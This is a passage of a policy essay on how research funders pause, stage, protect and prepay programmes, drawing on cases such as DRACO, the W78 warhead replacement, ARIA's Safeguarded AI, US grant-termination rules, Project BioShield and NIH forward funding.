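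DARPA's case for stopping depended partly on a forecast about Starship, SpaceX's very large rocket, which had flown nine tests by then, only four of them considered successful. McHenry accepted that nuclear thermal engines were still more efficient than chemical ones, but judged that it would take "a long time to earn back that efficiency". This was a reasonable ground for the decision, even though nothing had gone wrong with the physics.

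Interest has since moved towards nuclear-electric propulsion. McHenry said that DARPA was considering such a project, and in March 2026 NASA announced a nuclear-electric spacecraft, Space Reactor-1 Freedom, which it wants to launch towards Mars by the end of 2028. As of December 2026, no country has flown a nuclear thermal rocket, and the 1969 tests are still the closest anyone has come.

The interruptions may not fully explain this record, but they did make development more expensive. Each new programme had to find new staff and develop new fuel, and its sponsor faced most of the development cost again. If NERVA had produced a flight engine in the 1970s, DARPA could have compared launch prices with the cost of building another engine, which would have been much lower than the cost of developing one.

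The sponsors wanted four different machines. An engine designed for a Mars expedition would not have suited a missile interceptor, and neither project went ahead. Continuous funding from 1973 would probably have given the United States a working engine but no mission for it for 50 years. The stronger criticism is that nobody kept a small programme going on the problems that all the thermal designs shared, such as making fuel that can survive hot hydrogen and finding a legal way to test it. That would have cost much less than an engine, and it might have saved DRACO several years.

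### A warhead programme that prepared to restart

The W78 is an American nuclear warhead that entered service on Air Force missiles in 1979. NNSA spent about $114.5 million between 2011 and 2014 studying how to replace it. The government then suspended the work, partly because money was short. It expected to resume after five years, in 2020, so NNSA had a date to prepare for, which none of the nuclear rocket engineers had.

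GAO, the auditor that investigated Fogbank, described the preparations in November 2018. In the first three years of the suspension, NNSA spent $4.3 million, left over from earlier budgets, on closing down the work and assessing how the delay would affect existing warheads. That was less than 4% of what the programme had already cost. Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory leading the design, wrote a close-out report.

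NNSA appointed a new programme manager in March 2017, more than a year and a half before work was due to resume. In early 2018 a review of nuclear policy brought the restart forward to 2019, to fit the timetable of the Air Force's new missile. The manager began adding government staff and contractors that spring while writing a plan to hire the rest. NNSA had learned from the W76, the warhead that needed Fogbank, to plan staffing before each phase of a programme.

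The original plan was for a warhead that both the Air Force and the Navy could use. By 2018 it was unclear whether the Navy would take part, so the manager started with tasks that any warhead programme needs, such as a schedule, a list of risks and a breakdown of the work. Officials told GAO that if the Navy did join, they would not have to redo anything planned for the first year.

In 2017 NNSA began requiring programmes to assess the maturity of their technologies at an early stage. The W78 replacement had already passed that stage, so staff carried out the assessment retrospectively, and the programme could then resume at the stage where it had stopped.

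The preparations were cheap partly because NNSA is a large permanent agency. The programme had no budget of its own after 2014, so NNSA used its general salaries budget to pay the staff who prepared the restart. Its laboratories were still working on other warheads, which gave their designers related work and advanced some of the technology. A university group that loses its only grant lacks both a general salaries budget and related work for its staff.

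GAO described a restart that had not yet happened, and it could not examine several of the plans because NNSA was still writing them. Its report is good evidence of how an agency can prepare, but it cannot show how much time or money the preparation saved. The suspension itself postponed a good deal of spending, since five more years of studies at the earlier rate of about $29 million a year would have cost around $143 million.

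### When a restart is cheap, and when it is dear

Birkler and colleagues thought that restarting production could be fairly simple if the original manufacturer was still in business, somebody had kept the essential information, and the main assembly tools had survived. The factory building mattered less, because companies had often moved the tools elsewhere.

They also advised checking whether the product was still in use. An aircraft in service needs repairs and spare parts, which keeps many of its suppliers in business. They concluded that several restarts would have cost more and taken longer if the manufacturer had not been overhauling the aircraft during the gap. They recommended deliberately giving manufacturers overhaul work when a restart was likely.

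Research programmes seldom have a product in service to keep their people's skills in use, but closely related work can do the same. NASA's own engine studies gave DRACO a team to join, and the warhead laboratories had other warheads to work on. A funder that wants to be able to restart a programme should look at what else the programme's staff could work on during a pause. The pause may do little damage if nearby projects need the same skills, but most of the skills will disperse if the programme is the only one of its kind.

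Whether the first team solved the central problem matters at least as much. A restart is expensive if it didn't, as when the Navy stopped work on the railgun without solving the problem of its barrel. The new team may have to spend as much on that problem as the old one would have. But the funder would have had to pay for that work even without an interruption, so only the extra spending on rehiring, retraining and repeating old work is a cost of having stopped.

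Changes outside the programme can make a restart more expensive even when the shutdown was careful. New rules on exhaust ruled out NERVA's test method, and no archive could have prevented that. A restart also costs more if the new sponsor changes the goal, but the change may be worth the cost. The expedition NERVA's engine was meant for had been cancelled, so resuming the work unchanged would have produced an engine without its intended use.

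Even an expensive restart can cost less than carrying on. Suppose a research team costs $3 million a year, and rebuilding it after a five-year gap would take two years and cost an extra $6 million. The gap saves $15 million, so a funder that is certain to want the work again still saves $9 million after paying to rebuild the team. If there is only a one-in-three chance that the funder will want the work again, the expected cost of rebuilding is $2 million and the expected net saving is $13 million.

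This calculation leaves out the value of the research. The funder loses whatever the team would have discovered in five years, then waits two more years while the new team learns the work. For a nuclear rocket with no mission, that delay mattered very little. The W78's replacement had to be ready for a new missile in 2030, so a slow restart could have left the missile without its intended warhead. A funder deciding whether to stop should ask when it will need the results and whether a new team could still produce them in time.

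## Staged commitments: paying in steps and stopping at agreed points

Funders often decide whether to stop a programme only when something forces them to, such as a budget cut or a new minister. A staged commitment schedules that decision between stages. The team knows when the next decision is due and what evidence will count, and the funder can stop then without breaking a promise.

### What the two sides agree in advance

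The right length for a stage depends on how long the research takes to produce informative results. If the funder has to decide whether to continue before the main experiment has finished, it will base that decision mostly on how well the team writes reports. Longer stages avoid this, but the funder then pays for longer before it can act on bad news.

Good criteria distinguish a failing project from a slow one and show what the project adds. ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, invited bids for a large AI grant in *Safeguarded AI* (2025). The call asked teams to propose a numerical measure for each goal and record how well off-the-shelf tools already scored. Teams also had to forecast their scores over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. A funder could then use these figures at any later gate to check whether a team was doing better than tools anyone could buy.

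ARIA gives most of the decision-making power to the director of each programme, according to an earlier call in the same series, *Safeguarded AI* (2025). Experts inside and outside the agency review the bids, but the director selects the projects and has to justify the choice internally. One person can decide faster than a committee and can back an unpopular idea. The drawback is that a new director may see the same project differently.

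Under ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), the agency reviews each grant every quarter against outputs that both sides agreed at the start. After hearing from the team, ARIA can continue the grant as planned, raise or cut it, redefine the outputs, require the team to fix a problem, or end the grant. Either side can also end the grant at any other time with 60 days' notice, so the review schedule does not protect a team from losing its grant between reviews.

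Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has stricter terms for the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. They appear in DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*:

| | ARIA | DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual review | Every quarter | Every month |
| Notice, by either side | 60 days | 30 working days, about six weeks |
| Redundancy and similar staff costs | Only for named people hired for the project | None |
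| Written exit plan | If ARIA asks | If DSIT asks |

DSIT's general terms set three months' notice, which the department shortened for this fund. Both notice periods are shorter than the 88-day gap typical of the late NIH grants, and that gap pushed some staff out of research. ARIA pays other costs that a team has taken on for the project and cannot get out of, up to the size of the grant.

ARIA also requires teams to store their data so that others can retrieve it, and to keep enough documents for somebody to reconstruct the main decisions. The exit plan must cover closing the work or handing it to another organisation. Together these terms come close to a planned shutdown. But unless ARIA asks for the plan early, the team will write it in its last 60 days, while its members are looking for other jobs.

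### What the right to stop is worth

Suppose a research programme has three stages, each of which costs 10 and has a 50% chance of success. The programme is worth 200 if all three succeed and nothing otherwise. The chance that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the expected benefit is 25.

A funder that commits to all three stages at the start spends 30 whatever happens:

Expected gain = 25 − 30 = −5

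A funder that pays in stages always pays for the first. It pays for the second only if the first succeeds, and for the third only if the first two succeed:

Expected cost = 10 + (0.5 × 10) + (0.25 × 10) = 17.5

Expected gain = 25 − 17.5 = +7.5

The research, the odds and the prize are the same in both cases, so the difference of 12.5 is money that the second funder does not spend on stages that can no longer lead to the prize. A sensible funder that could not stop would reject this programme, so researchers with a risky long-term idea also have a reason to accept gates.

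Gates also let a funder respond when the prize changes in value. On the same figures, it is possible to work out how small the prize would have to become before stopping made sense:

| When the funder decides | Chance of final success | Expected cost still to come | Smallest prize worth continuing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 12.5% | 17.5 | 140 |
| After stage 1 succeeds | 25% | 15 | 60 |
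| After stage 2 succeeds | 50% | 10 | 20 |

A programme that has passed both gates is worth finishing even if the prize has lost almost nine-tenths of its value, because fewer obstacles remain and each further pound buys a better chance of success. The money already spent is irrelevant. An outside change, like the fall in launch prices that helped to end the DRACO nuclear rocket, is therefore a much better reason to stop a young programme than to stop one that is nearly finished.

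All this assumes that the funder can tell whether a stage has succeeded, which is often hard in research. If the funder misreads one in five successful stages as failures and stops, the chance of final success falls to 8%, which gives an expected value of 16. Subtracting the expected cost of 15.6 leaves a gain of only 0.4, down from 7.5.

### What insecurity costs

Researchers know in advance that the funder will decide whether to continue. Those with other offers may leave before the decision, and those who stay may spend their time looking for jobs or preparing evidence for the funder. If this cuts each stage's chance of success from 50% to about 43%, the chance of final success falls to about 8%. The expected benefit and expected cost are then both about 16, so the staged plan is no better than funding nothing.

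The 43% is only the point at which the gain disappears. The NIH study measured how many people left after a funding gap, but we can't infer from that how much less likely their projects were to succeed.

In this example, committing to all three stages would still be worse, at −5, even if a secure team kept its 50% chance. If each stage instead has an 80% chance of success, full commitment gains 72.4 and staging gains 78. The right to stop is then worth only 5.6, because the funder would seldom use it. If insecurity lowered each stage's chance from 80% to 78%, staging would become the worse choice. Gates therefore suit speculative work best, and a long grant is probably better for a team that is likely to succeed and hard to replace.

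A funder that wants agreed stopping points can still reduce job insecurity. The easiest way is to decide whether to continue several months before the current stage's money runs out, so that people who will keep their jobs know it before they start looking elsewhere. The funder then has to decide without the stage's final results, and will probably make more mistakes.

The funder can also overlap the stages by releasing a fifth of the next stage's money before each gate, so that the team can begin the new work and keep its staff while it waits for the decision. If the funder then stops the programme, that money is wasted. In the example, this costs 1.5 on average and reduces the gain from 7.5 to 6. The overlap is worth the cost if insecurity would otherwise lower each stage's chance of success by more than about one percentage point.

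Guaranteed notice means paying the team for a fixed period after the funder has decided to stop. If the notice also costs a fifth of a stage, the average cost is again 1.5, because the funder pays for notice only when it stops. The advantage over overlapping stages is that the team can spend this money writing up its results and failures for anyone who might restart the work, rather than starting a stage that nobody will finish.

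### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a well-documented case of a funder stopping between stages. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. It was originally meant to let people use very capable AI in places such as power grids without having to trust it.

The method was mathematical assurance, carried out largely by AI. Human experts and AI assistants would model the grid and define what counted as safe. A powerful AI system in a secure facility would then design a controller for the grid and prove that the controller met that definition. If a safety check failed while the controller was running, a more cautious backup would take over. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

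The programme had three parts. Mathematicians and software developers would build the tools for writing models and checking proofs. A machine-learning team would adapt leading AI systems to help write the models, reason from them, verify safety and train the controllers. Other teams would try the results in industry.

ARIA began changing the plan long before it cancelled anything. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) records that, after public feedback, ARIA brought forward the first industry grants so that future users could influence the tools. By then it also expected to give all the machine-learning work to one organisation. That raised the stakes at the next gate, because one bidder would receive £18 million and the rest nothing.

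The winner had to be a non-profit body based in Britain, with strong security and a board committed to the public interest, because the work could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do so. There were probably few suitable organisations, so ARIA added a preliminary stage. In April 2025 it offered up to five teams a total of £1 million, enough for one or two people in each team to spend three and a half months writing a full bid. ARIA wanted more teams to produce careful proposals and to reduce the risk of the main award, which was worth £18 million.

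A full bid took a lot of work. ARIA asked for 30 to 50 pages, up to 40 of which could cover how the organisation would be run. It required evidence that other funders would put in at least £3.6 million if it chose the bidder, and preferred bids to include letters from people who had agreed to join. Teams without a preliminary grant could also bid, at their own expense.

### Stopping close to the deadline

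In an interview published by ARIA on 28 November 2025, David Dalrymple, the programme's director, said ARIA had abandoned the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed. The published deadline was 1 October, so unless ARIA had extended it, the decision probably came in September, about two months before the interview.

Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, showed the same pattern across the last four or five models. He now expected ordinary commercial models to soon have many of the abilities that the new organisation was supposed to develop. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose nobody.

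He had not considered that ARIA could withdraw so late. He mentioned his doubts to the agency's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed on a call soon afterwards.

ARIA stopped because the prize had become less valuable, not by applying its published criteria, which were about the quality of the bids. No team could have restored the prize's value by writing a better proposal. This corresponds to the point before stage 1 in the worked example, when a fall in the prize's value most easily justifies stopping. ARIA had spent at most £1 million on the preliminary grants and had not promised the £18 million to anyone.

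ARIA had warned bidders in April that it might fund no team, but only if it lacked confidence in all of them. It had also asked them to allow for general progress in AI when forecasting their results, so both sides knew that commercial models might catch up. But a team reading the call would have thought its main risk was losing to a better team.

### Where the money went

The £18 million stayed in the programme. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run Safeguarded AI since before it began, became director. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that ARIA moved the money into the mathematical tools. This was a large increase. ARIA had earlier offered £14.2 million for the tools' software and interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and was separately funding the 22 theory projects on its *Safeguarded AI*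 project list.

The tools' main intended users also changed from people to AI agents. Existing proof-checking software suits people working slowly, one file at a time. Ammann wants a system in which many AI agents can search for proofs in parallel, with interfaces that help people examine the assumptions behind those proofs. ARIA did not change the contracts of the teams already building the tools.

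The industry projects fared less well. Nine teams had started on them by April 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). ARIA had planned to pick two to four areas in July 2026 and pay for complete products. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA dropped this second round, let the existing projects run to their planned end, and was considering extensions for a few. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and is now testing its models with industrial partners. Most of the others have lost the next stage they had been working towards.

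ARIA redirected the applications money to cybersecurity. Proving that even ordinary software is secure has been extremely slow. According to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for bids issued on 20 May, the proof for seL4, the secure core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI could do most of the searching for proofs, and the checking program would reject any faulty ones.

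ARIA's call offered £20 million, mostly for small teams building software with proofs of its security. Each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building software and proving it secure, an independent team attacks the result for a week, and in the last week the builders agree a new target with ARIA. ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million.

In these cycles, the target can be dropped at an agreed point, but the team stays in place. If AI models improve so much that a task becomes trivial, the same people move to a harder one. This may be the best remedy for insecurity when a field is changing quickly, provided that the next target needs roughly the same skills. ARIA could not do this with the machine-learning phase because it had not yet hired a team.

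Bidding also became much less work. Builders had to write at most five pages, in a single round, and ARIA promised an answer within about a month of the July deadline. ARIA warns on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that it may make no awards in a given round, pause the call or close it early, but most teams can accept that risk because the application is so short.

### Weighing the decision

ARIA was probably right to stop, given what Dalrymple expected of commercial models, and it found another use for the money within the same programme. Cancelling before the deadline also spared the bidders a final round of work on a competition that would probably have had no winner.

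Some evidence suggests that the forecast was sound. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf models received a formal description of a program and had to write the program and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. So commercial models could already do part of the job. But the machine-learning team would also have worked on physical systems such as power grids, which are harder to model than software. ARIA has since moved its main tests to software, so those tests will not show what a specialist team could have added to the original plan.

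The programme's aim changed more than where the money went suggests. The first thesis relied on the hope of an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann judges that such an agreement is now less likely to come in time, and the programme concentrates on making society more resilient to AI, starting with secure software. The mathematics is largely the same. Someone who valued the original programme as a way to control very powerful AI has still lost something, although continuing to pursue an unattainable agreement would not have helped them either.

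Cancelling the phase also removed the main plan for continuing the programme's work after it ended. ARIA had asked bidders how they would fund the new organisation after the programme, and it planned to hand that organisation the upkeep of the tools' code in August or September 2027. Ammann now lists the tools' long-term maintenance among the open questions. If ARIA has not found someone to maintain them by the time the programme closes at the end of 2027, nobody will be responsible for the tools that the extra £18 million was spent improving.

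The bidders' losses are harder to assess, because none of them seems to have published an account. In its terms, ARIA estimated that a full bid would take one or two people three and a half months, so a team without a preliminary grant could have done up to seven person-months of skilled work for nothing. Teams with a grant were paid for their time, but they too may have used up goodwill with donors and with people who had promised to join. Some of the work may be reusable, since a plan for running a safe AI non-profit could interest another funder.

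ARIA could have covered much of this cheaply. Paying ten unfunded teams £50,000 each for a nearly finished bid would have cost £500,000, less than 3% of the money ARIA had just freed. It could also have told bidders in June which abilities in commercial models would lead it to cancel. METR publishes its results, so the teams could have followed the same evidence as Dalrymple and decided for themselves when to stop writing.

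## Ring-fenced and prepaid money: how far a promise binds

Even if a team passes every gate, the minister or foundation president who promised the money may have left by the time the next instalment is due, and the successor may want something else. A funder can make its promise harder to break, but somebody can nearly always break it. It matters to a research team who can do so and how much trouble that person would face.

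| Arrangement | What a successor must do to undo it | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | Announce a new one, or nothing at all | Everything |
| Multi-year budget plan | Issue a new budget | Later years, and each programme's share |
| Grant with a termination clause | Send a letter citing the clause | Money the team has not yet spent |
| Money appropriated in advance | Get the legislature to take it back | Money not yet under contract |
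| Body protected by statute | Get the legislature to change the law, or wait for a time limit to pass | The body's budget and its choice of projects |
| Endowment | Usually, persuade trustees or a court to change its purpose | The choice of projects, and investment losses |

This order is approximate. Ending one grant takes much less effort than rewriting a national budget, but a grant holder can at least go to court over the grant agreement.

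Even a law can state only an intention to fund research. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but an authorisation only sets out what Congress may later provide. Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion for that year.

### When a US agency can end a grant

Most American research grants follow the Uniform Guidance, a set of rules written by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Section 200.340 lists the grounds on which an agency may end a grant early, such as a breach of the grant's conditions. OMB's *Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2020) added a much broader ground, allowing an agency to end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The change took effect that August, three months before most of the other revisions.

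This was a separate ground for termination in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 200.340 Termination* (2023). OMB rewrote the section in 2024. Under the current wording in eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, an agency can use the ground only under the terms of the grant and only as far as the law allows. The agency must also set out all its termination provisions "clearly and unambiguously" in the award. But the section does not define agency priorities or settle whether an agency can rely on priorities it adopted after making the grant.

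In August 2025 President Trump told agencies to go further in an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). With some exceptions, every discretionary grant, meaning one that an agency chooses to award, must allow "termination for convenience". This government contracting term means that the agency can stop the grant even if the recipient has done nothing wrong. Agencies must put the term into new grants and into amendments to old ones. Political appointees must also review grants every year for progress and for consistency with the agency's priorities.

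The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Grant Slam* (2025) reads the order as an effective concession that most existing grants gave agencies no such power. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because the order also lets agencies "clarify" that they already have it. A long grant paid in yearly instalments is probably easy to amend, since the agency can attach new terms when it releases the next year's money.

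Researchers, universities and states had been suing for months by then. The most important rulings are about which court should hear these cases. The Tucker Act of 1887 sends most claims for money under a contract with the US government to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award compensation but generally cannot order an agency to restart a grant. In April 2025 the Supreme Court found, by five votes to four, that a dispute over cancelled teacher-training grants probably belonged there (*Department of Education v. California*).

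The Supreme Court reached the same view of NIH's terminations that August, in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*. A judge in Massachusetts had ordered NIH to restore grants worth about $783 million. The Court suspended that part of his ruling but left in place the part that struck down the internal guidance behind the terminations. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote decided both points, thought that researchers could challenge the policy in an ordinary federal court but had to claim the money elsewhere. Both Supreme Court decisions were emergency orders, and neither settled what "agency priorities" means.

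The choice of court matters greatly to a laboratory because compensation may take years, and in the study of late NIH grants, people left after gaps of a few months. Judges on the Court of Federal Claims have also disagreed about whether an ordinary grant counts as a contract. Constitutional claims can stay in the ordinary courts. In September 2025 a judge in Boston ruled that the government had cut off Harvard's grants in retaliation for protected speech, and the government appealed. But few teams could bring such a claim if their funder had merely changed its mind.

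The rules may soon change again. In May, OMB proposed turning its guidance into binding regulation in *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). It argued that oversight had not kept up with the growth in grants, and that agencies had used grants to promote policies unrelated to the purposes Congress had authorised. CBPP, a think tank that opposes the administration's policy, objects in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) that the rule would politicise how grants are awarded and cancelled.

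Congress has barred OMB from issuing or finalising the rule before the stopgap spending law expires on 11 December (section 157, Congressional Record, 2026). OMB was still consulting tribal governments in November, ahead of a final decision, according to Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on 3 December that OMB had asked Congress to include exceptions in another stopgap, running to 31 March. The campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* warns that none of the proposed spending bills would renew the block.

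The 2024 wording therefore still applies in early December 2026, but it may not last the month. The block does not suspend the executive order, and agencies can still write termination terms into new grants. Some agencies also want more power to end grants. *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Department of Education ended more than $2 billion of grants in progress in 2025, often over the objections of courts, and has since proposed rules that would give it more freedom to do so.

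The administration's argument is serious, because a five-year grant can outlast a four-year presidency and voters expect the government they elect to control what it spends. But a government can change direction without ending any grants early. If every grant lasts five years and an equal number expire each year, a new government can replace 80% of them within four years with grants of its own choosing. The power to terminate grants mainly lets it move faster. Speed is valuable when a project turns out to be dangerous, but much less so when it is merely unfashionable. An agency can already stop a fraudulent project for breaking the conditions of its grant.

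### Ten years of money for biodefence

Project BioShield was an American programme to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other unconventional attacks. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the government wanted companies to develop such products, but the products had almost no other buyers. Companies were reluctant to spend years on a vaccine that a future Congress might decline to buy.

Congress therefore provided the money before the products existed. The Homeland Security appropriations act for 2004 set aside $5.593 billion, available until 30 September 2013. The government could commit at most $3.418 billion of it in the first five years, and at most $890 million in the first year. The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 set the rules for using the reserve and barred spending it on administration. The government would normally pay on delivery, with no more than 10% of a contract's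 value paid in advance.

In the first large contract, signed in November 2004, the government agreed to buy 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small Californian company, for $877.5 million. The government cancelled the contract in December 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial. It had not paid for any doses, so the purchase money stayed in the reserve, which the government later used to buy treatments for anthrax and botulism, and a smallpox vaccine that doctors used widely against mpox in 2022. Ring-fencing had kept the money for its original purpose while leaving the government free to drop a failing supplier.

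Between 2009 and 2013, however, Congress moved about $2.3 billion of the reserve, roughly 40% of the original sum, to other accounts. Most of this paid for developing countermeasures that were not yet ready to buy, and the rest went to pandemic flu and basic research. That may have been a better use of the money, because small companies were struggling to survive until they had something to deliver. But a company that had invested because of the reserve now had a smaller reserve to rely on.

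After 2013 Congress returned to yearly votes. It authorised $2.8 billion for the next five years and provided about $2.2 billion, or 80%. On this crude comparison, a larger share of the promised money arrived under yearly votes than under the ten-year reserve. The reserve's main advantage was that the whole sum was set aside at the start, so the government could sign a contract as large as VaxGen's without waiting for several years' budgets.

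### A research agency that ministers cannot close until 2032

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 protects ARIA's existence but not its budget. Ministers cannot dissolve the agency by regulations until February 2032, ten years after the Act became law. Those regulations would need Parliament's approval but not a new Act. The Act also allows ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure, so a minister would find it hard to argue that a few failed projects showed the agency was not doing its job.

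The Act allows ministers to make grants to ARIA but sets no minimum budget. Although the government initially pledged £800 million, a later minister could cut the grant to almost nothing and leave the agency with no programmes. Parliament could also repeal the Act at any time. ARIA survived the change of government in July 2024, which is mildly encouraging, although Labour had not proposed to close it.

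The ten-year limit prevents a quick and quiet closure of ARIA, because a minister who wanted to close it early would have to ask Parliament for a new law and defend the decision in public. The limit does not protect ARIA's programmes from ARIA itself, which was free to drop the £18 million phase of Safeguarded AI.

### When the total is safe and the parts are not

UKRI has the same problem on a larger scale. Its total budget is rising, but its physics and astronomy council still has to bring its costs £162 million below forecast by 2030. The council's core budget rises slightly in cash terms, from £835 million in 2026 to £842 million in 2030, according to Times Higher Education. If prices rise by 2% a year, though, that budget will buy about 7% less in 2030 than in 2026.

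Ministers had not promised the council a particular share. They had told UKRI to concentrate on fewer things, and UKRI is moving money towards nine areas from the government's industrial strategy. A council with expensive machines to run has little room to adjust, because much of the cost of a large facility is the same however many experiments it hosts. Grants to outside researchers are easier to cut, even if they did not cause the overspending.

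Britain's science ring-fence of 2010 had already shown how much the protection depends on what a funder chooses to include. While making deep cuts to public spending, the government fixed the science budget at £4.6 billion a year for four years and kept its promise not to spend that money on anything else. Science did far better than the rest of its department, whose budget fell by about a quarter.

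But the ring-fence covered only running costs, such as grants and salaries. The government cut planned spending on research buildings and equipment by more than 40%, then restored much of it in a series of one-off announcements. The ring-fenced sum was also fixed in cash, so if prices rose by 2% a year, it would buy about 8% less after four years.

In 2015 the government extended the ring-fence and included a new £1.5 billion fund for research on the problems of poorer countries, which also counted as overseas aid. When the government cut the aid budget in 2021, UKRI was about £120 million short of what it had already promised to projects. Scientists whose work depended on both budgets could lose funding if either was cut.

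The US Congress rejected President Trump's proposal to cut NIH's 2026 budget by 41% and kept the total roughly level. Yet spending on the health of racial and ethnic minorities fell by more than $1 billion in 2025, or 29%, while spending on AI and machine learning rose by $468 million, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). Researchers were removing words such as "equity" from grant titles and summaries, so some of the fall may be relabelling, but not all of it is. The National Cancer Institute cut its funding for a cancer registry in the San Francisco area from $5.4 million in 2024 to $3.7 million in 2026, and Scarlett Lin Gomez, who runs it, let go about seven of her roughly 50 staff in the first year.

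A protected total does not guarantee that money arrives on time either. Before 2025, 0.7% of NIH's yearly payments on existing grants came 90 or more days late. The share was 3.9% in 2025 and 2.7% in 2026. Jennifer Troyer, who oversaw grants at one of NIH's institutes until the end of 2025, told NPR that officials outside the agency were stopping awards she had already signed, and that her institute had gone from 11 grants-management specialists to three.

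Rapid budget growth can also cause trouble. Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then held it roughly flat. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (Berg, 2026) shows that the share of applications that succeeded fell from over 30% to about 20% within a couple of years. The number of applications grew fastest just after the doubling ended, presumably because universities had hired more scientists while the budget was rising. Each researcher then had a worse chance of renewing a grant, even though NIH had more money than before the doubling.

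### Paying for the whole grant at the start

NIH normally pays for a grant one year at a time. With forward funding, it pays for every year at the start, so a later cut by Congress cannot interrupt the grant. The changeover is difficult because the funder has to pay for new grants in full while still paying yearly instalments on the old ones.

Suppose a funder has 100 a year and makes five-year grants that cost 1 a year each. It has 100 grants running. Each year 20 of them end, the other 80 take 80 of the budget, and the remaining 20 pays for the first year of 20 new grants. If the funder switches to full prepayment, each new grant costs 5 at once:

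| Year after the switch | Owed to old grants | Left for new grants | New grants | Grants running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 4 | 84 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 8 | 72 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 12 | 64 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 16 | 60 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 60 |

The number of new grants is back to normal in the fifth year, but the number running does not return to 100 until the ninth. Over the first four years the funder makes 40 fewer grants than it otherwise would have, equal to two full years of awards. The 200 those grants would have cost gradually builds up into a reserve for work the funder has promised but not yet paid for. The reserve reaches the full 200 at the end of the eighth year.

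The reserve is useful if the funder's income falls. If income halves to 50, a funder under the old system still owes 80 to existing grants, so it has to break some promises and cannot make any new grants. Under prepayment, every existing grant continues and the funder makes 10 new ones, though new applicants bear the whole cut.

Prepayment gives less protection against the funder itself. A research team usually draws the money as it spends it, so an agency that terminates a prepaid grant can keep whatever the team has not drawn. Prepayment can also harm the long programmes it is meant to protect. A 15-year programme that depends on five-year grants must win two renewals, and each competes for the same money as new grants. If a renewal comes up in the first year after the switch to prepayment, the programme is competing for four places instead of 20.

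NIH made part of this switch in 2025. It had long prepaid some grants, many of them small two-year awards for exploratory work. In the last three months of that budget year, with a great deal of money still to commit, it prepaid many more. The totals below are from AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), with the first two figures in the last column worked out from its percentages:

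| Budget year | Share of new and renewed research project grants that NIH prepaid | Money committed to them | New and renewed grants of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10% | $964 million | about 16,000 |
| 2025 | 25% | $2.1 billion | about 13,000 |
| 2026 | 22% | $1.9 billion | 15,680 |

Delays alone cannot explain why NIH made 3,000 fewer grants in 2025, because it spent its whole budget by the end of the year. Much of the money must have gone into fewer, larger awards. NIH committed $894 million to prepaid R01s, which had been rare. If those grants last five years, about $715 million of that was for later years. That $715 million could have paid for the first year of some 1,400 more R01s, at around half a million dollars each, so prepaying this one type of grant may account for nearly half of the drop.

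The effect is clearer at the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, which had to commit half the cost of its remaining research project grants upfront. It spent about the same on new and renewed R01s in 2025 as in 2024, but the number it awarded fell by 27%, from 661 to 485, according to figures that Pratx and colleagues collected. The institute's cut-off for funding applications went from roughly the top 10% in 2024 to a provisional top 4% in 2025.

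The number of new and renewed grants almost recovered in 2026, although NIH was still prepaying more than a fifth of its research project grants. Prepayment reduces the number of new grants mainly when the funder raises the share it prepays, and NIH did not raise its share again. If the funder in the example prepaid a quarter of its new grants each year, it would make 10 grants in the first year, about 16 in the second and 20 in the third.

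The administration wanted to prepay half of NIH's external awards, according to Harvard's *Congress Moves to Finalize FY26 Appropriations* (2026), but Congress used the 2026 spending law to bar any increase in the proportion. The report accompanying the law also included an instruction for NIH to "fund as many new awards as possible", as Skinner noted for SSTI, an American science-policy organisation. For a funder that had prepaid nothing before, prepaying half would cut the first year's new grants from 20 to about seven.

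The limit on prepayment seems to have worked because it was law. The think tank CBPP argues in *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026) that restrictions on the administration held only when they were clear, enforceable and in the statute itself. The administration frequently ignored instructions that appeared only in the accompanying reports. CBPP is campaigning for stronger restrictions, but the NIH limit fits its argument.

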